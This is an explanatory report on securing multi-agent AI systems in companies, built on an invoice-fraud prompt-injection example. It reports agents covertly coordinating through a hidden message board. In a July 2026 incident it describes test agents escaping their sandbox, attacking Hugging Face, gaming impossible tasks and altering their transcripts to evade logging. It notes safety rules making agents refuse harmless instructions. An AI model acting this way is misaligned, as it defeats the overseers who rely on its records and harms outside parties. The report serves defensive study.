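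*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on a simulated social network with 1,090 rumours from six real news events. A team of agents running on GPT-4.1-mini selected and arranged truthful posts to suggest a rumour without stating it. Other agents read the posts and reported what they thought had happened. For example, one agent read about a siege in a Sydney café and a count of 13 people, and concluded that there were 13 hostages.

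Twelve of the 14 models tested accepted more than 65% of the rumours. A "rumour" in the dataset isn't necessarily false, so these rates measure belief without enough evidence. Carefully arranging the posts raised acceptance. On one of the six events, the full team got 77.0% of the rumours accepted, compared with 26.8% for a single agent with one prompt.

Adding more agents as checkers didn't solve the problem. A majority vote among five agents still accepted 59.6% to 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. A judge that read the original posts and all five reports accepted 57.7% to 69.5%. The five voters ran on the same model and read the same posts, so their agreement added little evidence.

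A more useful check looked for a post that directly established the claim, and warned the agents if it found none. This raised the accuracy of their decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. But the check found such a post for only 38.8% of the non-rumour claims used for comparison, so a company that relied on it alone would also question many sound conclusions.

The same kind of mistake has happened outside these simulations. Hu and colleagues cite an incident that Anthropic reported, in which a Claude agent mistook a real company for part of an authorised security exercise. The company's name resembled the fictional target's, and the agent could reach the company's systems from the exercise network, but neither gave the agent permission to attack.

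### Collusion or a common cause?

An earlier paper on the same attack, *Lying with Truths* by Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), distinguishes "explicit colluders", which arrange the evidence to deceive, from "implicit colluders", which believe the false conclusion and pass it on. Implicit colluders aren't colluding in the ordinary sense, because they have no shared plan. Punishing or replacing them wouldn't help if their replacements read the same posts.

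Deliberate coordination can also be hard to see. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which agents coordinated covertly through messages that looked ordinary to an observer. They conclude that message content alone can't establish that agents are independent.

Hu and colleagues assigned the deceptive roles in their experiments. Their results show what models can do when told to deceive, but don't measure how often a company's agents would start colluding by themselves. Agents have coordinated without permission in at least one real incident, the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, but those agents were taking part in a security evaluation rather than doing everyday company work.

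If the manufacturer finds that two checking agents keep approving the same false invoices, it can rerun the cases without any link between the agents, including shared memory. If they still agree, a common cause is more likely, and the manufacturer can look for it by changing the model, the instructions and the source one at a time. If they stop agreeing, the link contributed to the agreement, but that doesn't prove collusion, because one agent may have repeated the other's mistake.

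## Can a company monitor all these interactions?

A company can record most of the messages its agents send each other through official channels, but people can't review them all, and agents may find channels the company isn't watching. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. They had coordinated on a message board hosted on OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI staff had come across such boards weeks earlier.

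### What must a trace contain?

A trace is the linked record of every step, message and tool call in one task, across all agents involved. To investigate the payment to the false Norden Tools account, the manufacturer would need seven details about each step.

| Detail | Example from the fraudulent payment | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Mail reader | Which agent introduced the account number? |
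| Receiver | Orchestrator | Which agents may have acted on it? |
| User on whose behalf | Nobody; a standing rule for overnight invoices | Who authorised the task? |
| Source of the content | A PDF from an unknown e-mail address | Where did the account number come from? |
| Permission used | The right to change bank details | Which right should the company restrict? |
| Change to memory | A new case note; the old and new account numbers | What does the company have to repair? |
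| Tool result | The bank's confirmation of a €4,800 transfer | Did the money leave? |

Suppose Norden Tools complains that it hasn't been paid. An investigator starts with the bank's confirmation and works backwards. The payment agent acted on a request from the orchestrator, which relied on a match reported by the supplier-record agent. That agent had changed the record a minute earlier, because the mail reader had notified the orchestrator of a new bank account.

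If the mail reader's message doesn't record its source, the investigator can't tell whether the information came from the supplier, a thief or a mistake by the model. If 60 invoices arrived that night, someone has to reread all 60. If the trace also leaves out changes to memory, the manufacturer may correct the supplier database and overlook the note in the case file.

The path from the e-mail to the bank has six links. Even if the software has an independent 95% chance of recording each one, it will record the whole path only 74% of the time (0.95⁶).

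### What do the OpenTelemetry conventions cover?

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* offers a shared format for part of this record. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises the data that software produces about its own operation. A span records one operation and includes an identifier linking it to the operation that triggered it. The conventions define spans for creating an agent, invoking an agent and executing a tool. According to Greptime (2026), which sells a database for such records, version 1.41 distinguishes calls to remote agents from calls within the same software.

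In a version from April 2026, the span for invoking an agent has only two fields that are always required, the name of the operation and the model's provider. Software should add the agent's name and a conversation identifier when it has them. The messages are optional. With the default settings, the manufacturer might therefore know that the orchestrator invoked the payment agent at 02:14 and how many tokens this used, but not which account the orchestrator told it to pay.

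No required or recommended field records the user behind the request or the permission the agent used. One field can identify a data source, such as the supplier database, but the manufacturer would have to add its own field to link an account number to a particular e-mail.

The format is also unfinished. OpenTelemetry labels it "Development" and tells existing software to keep producing the older version unless the user opts in to the new one, so agents from two vendors may describe the same event differently. OpenTelemetry's notice *Moved* says the format is now in a separate repository. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the move happened in June and that the new repository had no official release as of 21 August.

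Recording the messages creates a privacy problem. Anyone who can read the trace can see the confidential discount and the private phone number that the orchestrator passed on unnecessarily. If the bank runs the payment agent, the manufacturer's trace won't include the agent's internal steps.

### Why would almost every alert be false?

Suppose a large company's agents exchange one million messages a day, 100 of them malicious. A detector catches 95% of the malicious messages and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. That gives 95 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. At five minutes per alert, checking them all would take about 105 people an eight-hour day.

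Catching the last five malicious messages would barely change this. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%, or one false alarm for every 10,500 harmless messages.

A second detector could check only the messages the first one flagged. If it were equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, about 90 true alerts and 100 false ones would remain. But two detectors built on the same model would probably misjudge many of the same messages, which would leave far more false alerts.

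The company can also choose which messages to check. The table compares random sampling with risk-based sampling, which favours messages that could lead to a payment, a changed record or an e-mail to an outsider. The table's figures are based on the assumption that the riskiest 2% of messages include 80 of the 100 malicious ones.

| What the detector checks | Malicious messages checked | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
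|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 messages | 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| A random 20,000 | 2 | 2 | 200 | 0.9% |
| The riskiest 20,000 | 80 | 76 | 199 | 28% |

Random sampling reduces the workload but misses almost every attack. Risk-based sampling does much better, provided the company knows where the risk is. If the 2% of messages judged riskiest contained only 20 of the malicious ones, monitoring would catch 19 of those 20, and fewer than 9% of the alerts would be correct.

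A company should use this sampling to choose which records to review, and be more careful about which ones it deletes. The e-mail that started the fraud looked like any other invoice when it arrived. OpenTelemetry lists five fields that can matter for sampling the span that records an agent's creation: the operation, the provider, the model, the server's address and its port. None of them shows whether a stranger's text is involved or money is at stake.

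A company can check an action before it happens, without judging any messages. Suppose it makes 2,000 payments a day, and 30 go to suppliers whose account numbers changed in the past month. An employee could phone those 30 suppliers, using phone numbers recorded before the change, but would have to do so before the transfer. The calls would catch a false account number whether it arrived in a message or through the case file, even if every detector had missed it. They wouldn't catch a leaked discount.

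### Should a monitor watch one agent, one link or the whole system?

A monitor can detect only what appears in the data it receives, and Yang and colleagues describe a trade-off between how much of the system that data covers and how detailed it is. A local monitor may have a detailed history of one agent and its neighbours, while a system-wide monitor often works from coarser logs.

| What the monitor sees | What it could notice | What it would miss |
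|---|---|---|
| One agent | The mail reader's summary contains an instruction hidden in the PDF | Whether any other agent acted on it |
| One link | The mail reader asks the orchestrator for a change of bank details | The same claim passing through the case file |
| The whole graph | A payment depends on an account number whose only source is an e-mail | Communication outside the recorded channels |

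Most detectors that Yang and colleagues survey, including G-Safeguard, BlindGuard and SentinelNet, look for harmful agents by examining messages, past behaviour or the pattern of communication. SAIGuard acts earlier, predicting how a message would change the system's state so that it can stop the message before delivery. The survey compares what these detectors observe and when they intervene, but not how often they succeed. All of them depend on complete and unaltered records.

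### What could OpenAI see before the Hugging Face attack?

The July 2026 incident is the best-documented case of unplanned communication between agents. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and weren't supposed to contact each other or the internet, but they could install software from Artifactory, an internal package store they all shared.

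Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of these agents had used Artifactory as a message board. These 1,200 agents posted over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though OpenAI supplied the computing credits and could redact non-public information.

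Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI's report says they were looking for solutions, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One posted a request for a missing file | – |
| Around 26 May | Some reached the internet through Artifactory | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and disallowed internet access |
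| 27 June | Some had administrator access to Artifactory | After an alert about network scanning, responders found the board; on-call staff advised that the test needn't stop |
| 4–5 July | Their traffic made Artifactory unavailable | Responders found the takeover and shut that installation down |
| 8 July | They set up a new board on the rebuilt Artifactory and reached the internet | – |
| 11–13 July | They broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access |
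| 16–17 July | – | Hugging Face disclosed an incident; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| 19 July | They went further into OpenAI's own systems | A security tool flagged unusual activity |
| 20 July | – | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack |

So people at OpenAI had seen a board twice before the attack. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise in early July that the board existed or that the agents' communication mattered. Responders treated the break-in as the problem. They removed a shared password and blocked the vulnerable routes, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes, with hindsight, that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

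The new board was harder to recognise. The agents wrote messages as folder names, and could create folders with the same permissions they needed to install software. The part of Artifactory they used held about 20 million files and folders, and around 1.2 million had names starting with "zz". The agents' tool listed names in reverse alphabetical order, so this prefix put messages at the top. Once investigators knew about the prefix, a simple text search found most of the agents involved. Before that, a log of official messages between agents would not have helped, because the agents had sent none.

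No single company had a complete record of what happened. Hugging Face could see an attacker using stolen credentials, and OpenAI had the files of agents that had collected some. OpenAI connected the two on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials in those files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. The manufacturer and its bank would need to combine their records in the same way.

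### How reliable were the records?

Wijk and colleagues had transcripts of about 1,300 agents, but these covered only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some agents' environments had been reset, which deleted recent steps. Agents had also exchanged files on outside services.

Some agents also found a way to alter the record, making a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such entries. Wijk and colleagues found only small tests of this method, but they couldn't rule out subtler cases. OpenAI, however, states that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its monitors and graders ultimately see. The two reports may refer to different logs, but neither resolves the discrepancy. A company should record tool calls with a system outside the environment that the agent controls, and compare that record with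 the logs of the system that received the calls.

### Would better monitors have caught it?

OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The monitor reads a model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. The agents had stated their plans openly in that reasoning. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes and expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

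A second system, auto-review, has another model check tool calls that require extra permissions. In preliminary tests, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each agent run that OpenAI checked.

These results are encouraging but weak as evidence. OpenAI ran the tests after it knew what to look for. Its report also gives no false-alarm rate for either system, which matters because a detector with an excellent catch rate can still be impractical, as the calculation above shows. Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, so their report doesn't confirm the claims. Many companies also couldn't copy the first monitor, because A2A doesn't require a remote agent's owner to reveal the agent's reasoning.

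Wijk and colleagues' detectors also had trouble. The detector that found the 96 altered transcripts missed several others, including the one from the agent that started the main board. Another found that at least 20% of agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier versions with looser criteria put the figure near 50%. A company can learn little from a detection rate unless it knows exactly what the detector counts.

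### Can software find the responsible agent and step?

Once a company knows that a task failed, it has to find out which agent caused the failure and at which step. Researchers test automated methods for this on logs where the answer is already known. *Who&When*, a set of such logs from 2025, has become a common test. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes the three methods that *Who&When* introduced. A language model reads the whole log at once, goes through it step by step, or repeatedly halves the section it is searching. Even leading models did very poorly at finding the exact step.

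*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the two usual scores for methods that trace a failure to its source. Step accuracy is the share of cases in which a method picks the exact step that caused the failure. Agent accuracy counts any step by the right agent as correct, so a method can score well on it and still point to the wrong message.

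*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested EMFA, a method that follows how errors pass from step to step. EMFA had the best step accuracy on both parts of *Who&When*, but step accuracy was still markedly lower than agent accuracy for every method. For example, a variant that had a language model screen the logs directly found the right agent in 53% of hand-crafted systems and the right step in 19%. For algorithm-generated systems, it found 42% and 29%.

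Newer methods also try to make the search faster or easier. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) found the step more accurately than methods based on language models and needed 79% less computing time than the fastest of them. AgentRx, which *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* also describes, first has a model write rules that a correct run should follow, then checks every step against them. For the invoice system, one rule might be that an account number must not come only from an e-mail.

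However, researchers don't fully agree on which step is responsible. *A Mechanistic Study* looks for the earliest step whose error causes the failure, which here would be the mail reader's false report. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) looks for the step after which failure is inevitable. If the payment agent could still have stopped the payment, that step would be the transfer itself. The manufacturer needs both answers, the first to find how the attack got in and the second to find the last chance to stop the payment.

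These tests also start from a known failure. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* points out that an agent can fail without any error message. The fraudulent payment, for example, would appear in the log as a completed task. An attacker may also plant misleading entries, while the logs in these tests contain accidental errors. At 19% step accuracy, an investigator can use the result to choose where to look first, but the company shouldn't use it to decide which agent to shut down.

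### Can guardian agents do the monitoring?

Gartner proposes that AI systems supervise other AI systems, since people can't keep up with the volume. It distinguishes three types of guardian agent.

- Reviewers check what agents produce. In the invoice system, one might compare the mail reader's summary with the PDF.
- Monitors track what agents do so that a person or another AI system can follow up. One might report that a supplier's account changed just before a payment.
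- Protectors adjust or block actions and permissions while the system is running. One might hold the payment.

In Gartner's 2025 webinar poll, 52% of 125 respondents said their agents focused or would focus mainly on internal administration, such as IT, personnel and accounting, so the invoice system is close to a typical case.

The obvious objection to monitoring every interaction is cost. If a guardian reads 2,000 tokens per message at $1 per million tokens, checking a million messages a day costs $2,000 a day. If it also rereads the ten previous messages each time for context, the cost rises to about $22,000 a day. A thorough investigation costs far more. Wijk and colleagues used around $400,000 in credits on about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly $300 each, though many of these transcripts ran to millions of tokens.

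Guardians also add interactions. Connecting one guardian to all five invoice agents raises the number of message links from four to nine. If the guardian can block payments, a fault in it can stop the company from paying anyone.

Attackers can also target the guardian. If it reads the doctored invoice, it can follow the same hidden instruction that the mail reader did. Yang and colleagues warn that broad oversight concentrates sensitive data and control in one place, though they found little direct evidence on attacks against it.

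The Hugging Face investigation is a mild example of how an AI reviewer can go wrong. Wijk and colleagues used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and about 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. The reviewing agents often adopted the attackers' point of view. One didn't make clear that an attempt to change Hugging Face's code was malicious, even though it involved stolen credentials and a misleading description. The researchers saw no sign that the reviewing agents were lying deliberately, but couldn't rule it out.

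These objections are weaker for simple checks. Gartner's definition of guardian agents also allows for fixed rules. A program that compares two account numbers costs almost nothing to run, and no text in an invoice can make it treat different numbers as the same. The manufacturer would need a language model only for questions that a rule can't settle, such as whether a supplier's explanation is plausible.

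### How far does the incident resemble a company's system?

The scale of the attack is weak evidence of how often ordinary business agents would behave this way. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The tests also ran without the safeguards of OpenAI's products. In preliminary experiments, the product's software and instructions reduced by more than a hundredfold the models' tendency to break into systems outside their task.

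The tasks were also unusual. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Other parts of the story could happen in many companies. In an early case from OpenAI's report, on 8 May, an agent in training was given an office task. It had to fill in a spreadsheet but couldn't open the linked files, so it tried to get internet access through Artifactory. Business agents also run into missing files, and they often share storage and passwords. The manufacturer's case file would make a better message board than Artifactory because the agents are supposed to write to it.

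The human response is probably the part that applies most to other companies. Several groups at OpenAI each saw a piece of the problem and handled it as a local fault. A company with less security expertise is unlikely to do better unless one team is responsible for connecting reports from different groups.

### How many companies can see traffic between their agents?

The available surveys don't show whether a company can monitor all the interactions between its agents. Gartner's poll counts the agents that companies have deployed, but doesn't distinguish companies that record every message from those that record none. The survey by the software vendor Salesforce comes closer, because it gives an idea of how many agents are connected. Salesforce estimates that half of all agents work in isolation, but its estimate doesn't cover whether anyone can see what passes between the others.

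Probably few companies have a complete view, since the shared logging format is unfinished and leaves out message content by default. Vendors of monitoring software benefit from publishing low figures, so the wording of their survey questions matters. A company that records only token counts will answer yes to "Do you monitor your agents?" A stricter question would be whether the company could name every agent, message and document that led to a given payment last week.

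## How can a company reduce the interactions it has to trust?

A company can use fewer agents, remove links that no task needs, and restrict what passes through the rest. Kim and colleagues found that one agent performs as well as a group on several tasks. In such cases, one agent is usually the better choice because it exchanges no messages with other agents that an attacker could exploit. The exception is a job that requires both reading text from strangers and using dangerous permissions. If a single agent read the invoice mailbox and also made transfers, one successful prompt injection could lose the company money.

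Ordinary programs can replace some agents. The steps for paying a routine invoice never change, so a program can take over the orchestrator's job of comparing account numbers and requesting the payment. The manufacturer would then need language models mainly for reading invoices and writing summaries.

The manufacturer can keep all five agents and still remove routes between them. For example, if only the orchestrator can write to the case file, four of the 20 one-way routes remain.

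*Securing the Swarm* (Gentyala, 2026) recommends blocking every link between agents that the company hasn't explicitly declared. A new agent then starts with no links, and someone has to justify each one that is added. No topology (the pattern of links between agents) is a safe default, though. Hagag and colleagues found that the safest topology in one test environment was the riskiest in another.

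### Dividing agents into groups

Sixty agents in a full mesh have 60 × 59 ÷ 2 = 1,770 links. Suppose a company divides them into six groups of ten and lets only one agent in each group, the gateway, communicate with the other groups. The groups have 45 internal links each, 270 in all, and the six gateways have 15 links among themselves. The total is 285 links, 84% fewer than in the full mesh.

| Arrangement of 60 agents | Links inside groups | Links between gateways | Total |
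|---|---|---|---|
| One mesh | 1,770 | – | 1,770 |
| Six groups of ten | 270 | 15 | 285 |
| Twelve groups of five | 120 | 66 | 186 |
| Twenty groups of three | 60 | 190 | 250 |
| Six groups of ten, each a star around its gateway | 54 | 15 | 69 |

Twelve groups of five have the fewest links of the four arrangements that use meshes. But a company should group agents by task and permissions, even if this leaves more links. Splitting one task between two groups would send its routine messages through two gateways.

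Grouping also slows the spread of errors. As given earlier, errors grow when β × ρ(A) > δ. Replacing the mesh with six groups of ten lowers ρ(A) from 59 to about 9.9. With a susceptibility (β) of 0.02, the product falls from 1.18 to 0.20, which is below the disappearance rate (δ) of 0.25, so errors die out instead of growing.

But if the gateways forward everything, every agent can still reach the other 59 in at most three steps, so the gateways have to block messages that no task requires. AWS's *Secure multi-agent orchestration* recommends grouping agents with similar roles and risks into "trust zones" and allowing traffic between zones only along documented paths. It also recommends circuit breakers, which stop calls to a failing agent before the failure spreads. AWS sells the services it recommends for this and gives no measurements of how well they work.

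### What does a gateway cost?

The delay depends on how the gateway checks messages. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, signing and checking took 15 milliseconds per message, which added 225 milliseconds (4.7%) to a job with 15 messages. Checking with a language model can take much longer. The language-model checker in *AgentVisor* (2026) made responses take about 1.4 times as long in normal use and 1.7 to 2.3 times as long during attacks.

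A gateway also concentrates access, because an attacker who controls one can read or change whatever passes between its group and the others. AWS recommends signing and encrypting the messages themselves, so that an intermediary can't alter them unnoticed. But a gateway can't check the content of a message it can't decrypt, so the company has to decide what each gateway may read.

Finally, gateways can fail. A gateway that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. A message between groups needs two of them, so that route is down for about 17.5 hours a year if they fail independently. A backup helps with crashes, but an attack that works on the first gateway will probably work on an identical backup.

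### Keeping outside text away from agents that can act

The mail reader's free-text message let the attacker's request reach the orchestrator. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSys*, tested a design that narrows this route. A main agent decides which details it needs before any agent opens the outside text. A short-lived worker agent then reads the text and returns only those details. Applied to the Norden invoice, with stricter checks than AgentSys uses, the process would be:

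1. The orchestrator requests five fields: supplier number, invoice number, amount, due date and account number.
2. A new mail reader, with no memory of other invoices, reads the PDF and fills in the fields.
3. Ordinary software rejects the result if it has missing or extra fields, if the amount isn't a number, or if the supplier number isn't in the database.
4. The orchestrator receives the five values, and the software deletes the mail reader's working memory.

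The attacker's request to update the supplier record can't be passed on now, because there is no field for it. The PDF can still supply a false account number, but that number won't match the one on file, so the payment stops.

AgentSys itself accepts any reply that software can read as a JSON object (JSON is a common format for structured data). The reply can include extra fields, and a text field can still contain an instruction. When a worker requests a tool that changes something, a second model compares the request with the user's task without seeing the outside text. The second model doesn't check the main agent's own tool calls, so the manufacturer would need a separate rule for payments.

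Deleting the outside text matters because an instruction that stays in an agent's input can take effect at any later step. In undefended tasks with four tool calls, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time when the malicious text arrived with the first call and 15.4% when it arrived with the second.

### Tracking where information came from

A correctly formatted account number can still belong to a thief. To guard against this, the software can attach a label such as "unverified e-mail" to the number and keep the label attached when agents store the number or pass it on. The payment software then blocks payments to any account with that label. Only an employee who has phoned the supplier can remove the label.

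*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) relates such defences to Biba's integrity model, an older rule from computer security. Under this rule, an agent that has read untrusted information may not authorise a sensitive action.

These defences depend on correct labels. Narisetty and colleagues point out that an employee can paste in text from a stranger, which the software then treats as the employee's own words. One system, FIDES, treats unlabelled information as trusted. The manufacturer should choose the opposite default, although it will cause more interruptions. "Unverified" labels also spread, because a summary of 60 invoices becomes unverified if one of them is. If nearly everything carries a warning, employees may stop paying attention to the warnings.

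### Limits on delegation, spending and irreversible actions

A company can limit delegation depth, which restricts how many agents can take part in one chain of requests. For ten agents in a mesh, allowing at most three agents per chain cuts the number of possible delegation chains from 9.9 million to 810. The software can put a counter in each request, lower it at every hand-off and reject the request when the counter reaches zero. The limit would also cut off the delegation loop that Malla and Siby tested.

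Spending limits should cover both computing costs and payments. A limit of €5,000 per payment wouldn't stop one false invoice for €4,800, or even ten. A daily limit of €5,000 on total payments to recently changed accounts would cap the loss at €15,000 if the manufacturer took three days to notice.

Gentyala recommends that a person approve irreversible actions such as transfers. He also proposes deciding when to involve a person with a risk score, which multiplies the possible impact by one minus the agent's confidence. This score would fail when an attack has convinced the agent. If the agent is 99% confident in a false account number, a transfer with an impact of 100 scores only 1. A fixed rule, such as requiring approval for the first payment to any changed account, doesn't depend on the agent's judgment. A waiting period of a few days can also give the real supplier time to object.

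### How well do these defences work?

Wen and colleagues compared AgentSys with ten other defences on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection test mentioned earlier. The table shows some of their results with GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 63.5% |
| Spotlighting: marks outside text | 35.2% | 59.9% |
| PIGuard: detects injected instructions | 0.9% | 43.3% |
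| Progent: checks each tool call against rules | 7.2% | 63.4% |
| CaMeL: fixes the plan before reading outside text | 0% | 30.0% |
| IsolateGPT: isolates applications from each other | 0% | 6.3% |
| AgentSys, separate workers only | 2.2% | 56.1% |
| AgentSys, complete | 0.8% | 64.4% |

IsolateGPT stopped every attack, but it also kept most of the work from getting done. How much CaMeL reduces performance depends heavily on the model. Narisetty and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 completed 77% of tasks under attack with CaMeL, compared with 84% without a defence. AgentSys maintained normal performance but used about four times as many tokens as an undefended agent. Wen and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

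*Beyond Single-Model Injection* also tested its four controls separately. Checking content at every boundary between agents lowered the success rate of attacks through tool outputs from 43% to 9.5%. Signing messages and recording their origin lowered the success rate of attacks between agents from 31% to 2.8%. The second result is surprising because a mail-reading agent that accepts a false invoice would still put a valid signature on its false report. The paper reports an overall success rate of 4.2% with all four controls, but its results by category average 3.2% when weighted by the number of attack types.

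The paper doesn't report how many normal tasks the protected system completed. The content check flagged 2.3% of harmless inputs. If that rate applied independently to each message in a 15-message job, about 29% of harmless jobs would trigger at least one false alarm.

### The multi-agent security tax

Defences can make agents less willing to cooperate. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, tested this in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. They sent one agent a malicious instruction that could lead the group to mix an explosive, and ran 180 simulations per defence across five OpenAI models. A second experiment tested whether agents still followed unusual but harmless instructions.

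Two of the defences added safety rules to the agents' instructions. The other two, called "vaccines", gave the agents false memories of having safely handled a different malicious request. Each type had a passive version, in which the agent only refuses, and an active version, in which it also works against the spread of the malicious instruction.

| Defence | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless instructions followed |
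|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive safety rules | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active safety rules | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The safety rules greatly reduced cooperation. With active rules, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o never caused an explosion, but it followed only 16.7% of harmless instructions, down from 91.7%. At the manufacturer, an agent like that might reject a real supplier's change of bank. On average, the vaccines improved security without measurably reducing cooperation, so the tradeoff isn't inevitable.

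Peigné and colleagues tested older models against simple attacks, and they measured cooperation only roughly, by whether agents followed odd instructions. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists coordinating many agents securely without losing efficiency as an open problem.

### Do the defences hold when attackers adapt?

A defence that does well against a fixed set of attacks can fail once attackers know how it works. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study by Nasr and colleagues of twelve defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Attacks designed around each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Repeated attempts also help attackers. In one test of Claude Opus 4.5 that Narisetty and colleagues cite, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63.0% with a hundred.

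Rules enforced outside the model may hold up better. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which enforces such rules, with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Progent lowered the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to get around it succeeded in 2.6% of cases. They used a single handwritten attack template, so they don't treat this as proof that such rules withstand adaptive attackers.

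AgentSys also held up fairly well when another model repeatedly refined the attacks. The average attack success rate across four kinds of task rose from 0.8% to 2.1%, but in banking, the kind closest to the invoice system, it rose from 2.8% to 6.9%. AgentVisor stopped every adaptive attack in its test, but those attacks relied on commands such as telling the checker to ignore its security check.

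A defence for medical systems did worse in *The Model Knows Better* (2026), which tested it against an attacker who could rewrite the malicious text up to five times, after seeing each answer. In a multi-agent system, the defence lowered the success rate of one such attack from 77% to 31% and of another from 64% to 27%. A company that accepts unlimited invoices from strangers should therefore limit retries and plan for some attacks to succeed.

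### Five questions for judging a defence

Yang and colleagues propose judging a defence by which attack path it closes, what it can observe, when it intervenes, what it has to trust, and what the company can still recover if the defence fails. The table applies these questions to two defences the manufacturer could use.

| Question | Fixed fields for the mail reader's messages | Phone call before paying a changed account |
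|---|---|---|
| Which path does it close? | Instructions from the PDF to the orchestrator by message | A false account number leading to a payment, whether it came by message or through the case file |
| What can it observe? | One message | The account number and the date it changed |
| When does it intervene? | Before the orchestrator receives the message | Before the transfer |
| What must it trust? | The software that checks the fields | The record of changes, the old phone number and the employee |
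| What can the company recover? | It can reject the message, but this doesn't repair anything the mail reader wrote elsewhere | It keeps the money, but the false number may remain in notes and records |

The fixed fields protect the orchestrator only if the mail reader has no other way to reach it. If the mail reader can still write to the case file, the attacker's request can reach the orchestrator through a note in that file. Yang and colleagues warn that blocking one step doesn't protect the whole system while another route to the same damage stays open.

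The phone call blocks more of the routes to the false payment but doesn't prevent leaks, so the manufacturer has to ask the questions separately for each kind of damage.

### Isolation and recovery

Isolation stops a compromised agent from doing further damage. Recovery, which also undoes the effects it has already had, requires a company to find everything the attack changed, cancel permissions that came from it, repair stored information and check that the protection works again. After the Norden fraud, the manufacturer could proceed as follows:

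1. Stop payments and outgoing e-mail, block all writing to the case file and cancel the affected agents' credentials.
2. Save a copy of the logs and the case file as evidence.
3. Trace the false account number forward to every note, record and report that used it.
4. Restore the supplier record and remove or correct the affected notes.
5. Restart the agents, then use test invoices to check that they don't use the false number again.

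Step 4 is easier if the case file keeps earlier versions. The manufacturer could restore the version from just before the attacker's e-mail arrived, but that would also erase every legitimate note since then. At 60 invoices a night, restoring the file after three nights would mean redoing the notes on about 180 invoices. If the case file also records each note's source, the manufacturer could remove only the affected notes and avoid most of that work.

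Restoring memory can't reverse a transfer or remove a report from the outside accountant's inbox, so the manufacturer has to contact the bank and the accountant. Yang and colleagues stress timing because blocking a message before delivery can prevent a change to memory that is hard to undo later.

They also found that researchers evaluate recovery less directly than prevention or containment. One likely reason is that attack success rates measure only whether the attacker reached the goal. The simulations by Peigné and colleagues, for example, end when the laboratory explodes. To measure recovery, researchers would have to keep the damaged system running and know which later changes the attack caused, and few studies record that.

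### When do several agents make a system safer?

The best evidence that dividing work can improve security comes from AgentSys, where separate workers alone prevented most of the successful attacks.

Giving agents separate permissions doesn't by itself reduce the interactions a company has to trust, as the password thefts in Malla and Siby's experiment showed. The agent that held the passwords also needed an independent way to check the web address, with software enforcing the check so that no other agent could persuade it to skip the check.

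A second agent's check also needs its own source of evidence, such as a protected supplier record. Without one, adding agents may make little difference. In *The Model Knows Better*, one of the two adaptive attacks succeeded in 35% of cases against a single defended agent and 31% against a defended multi-agent system. The other succeeded in 29% and 27%, respectively.

The separation must also apply to agents that instruct other agents. In the original invoice system, the orchestrator can request both a change of bank details and a payment to the new account. An attacker who influences the orchestrator can therefore combine the permissions that the manufacturer divided between two agents. The manufacturer can prevent this by having an employee approve changes to bank details in a system the orchestrator can't access.

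## What do security agencies and standards bodies ask of companies?

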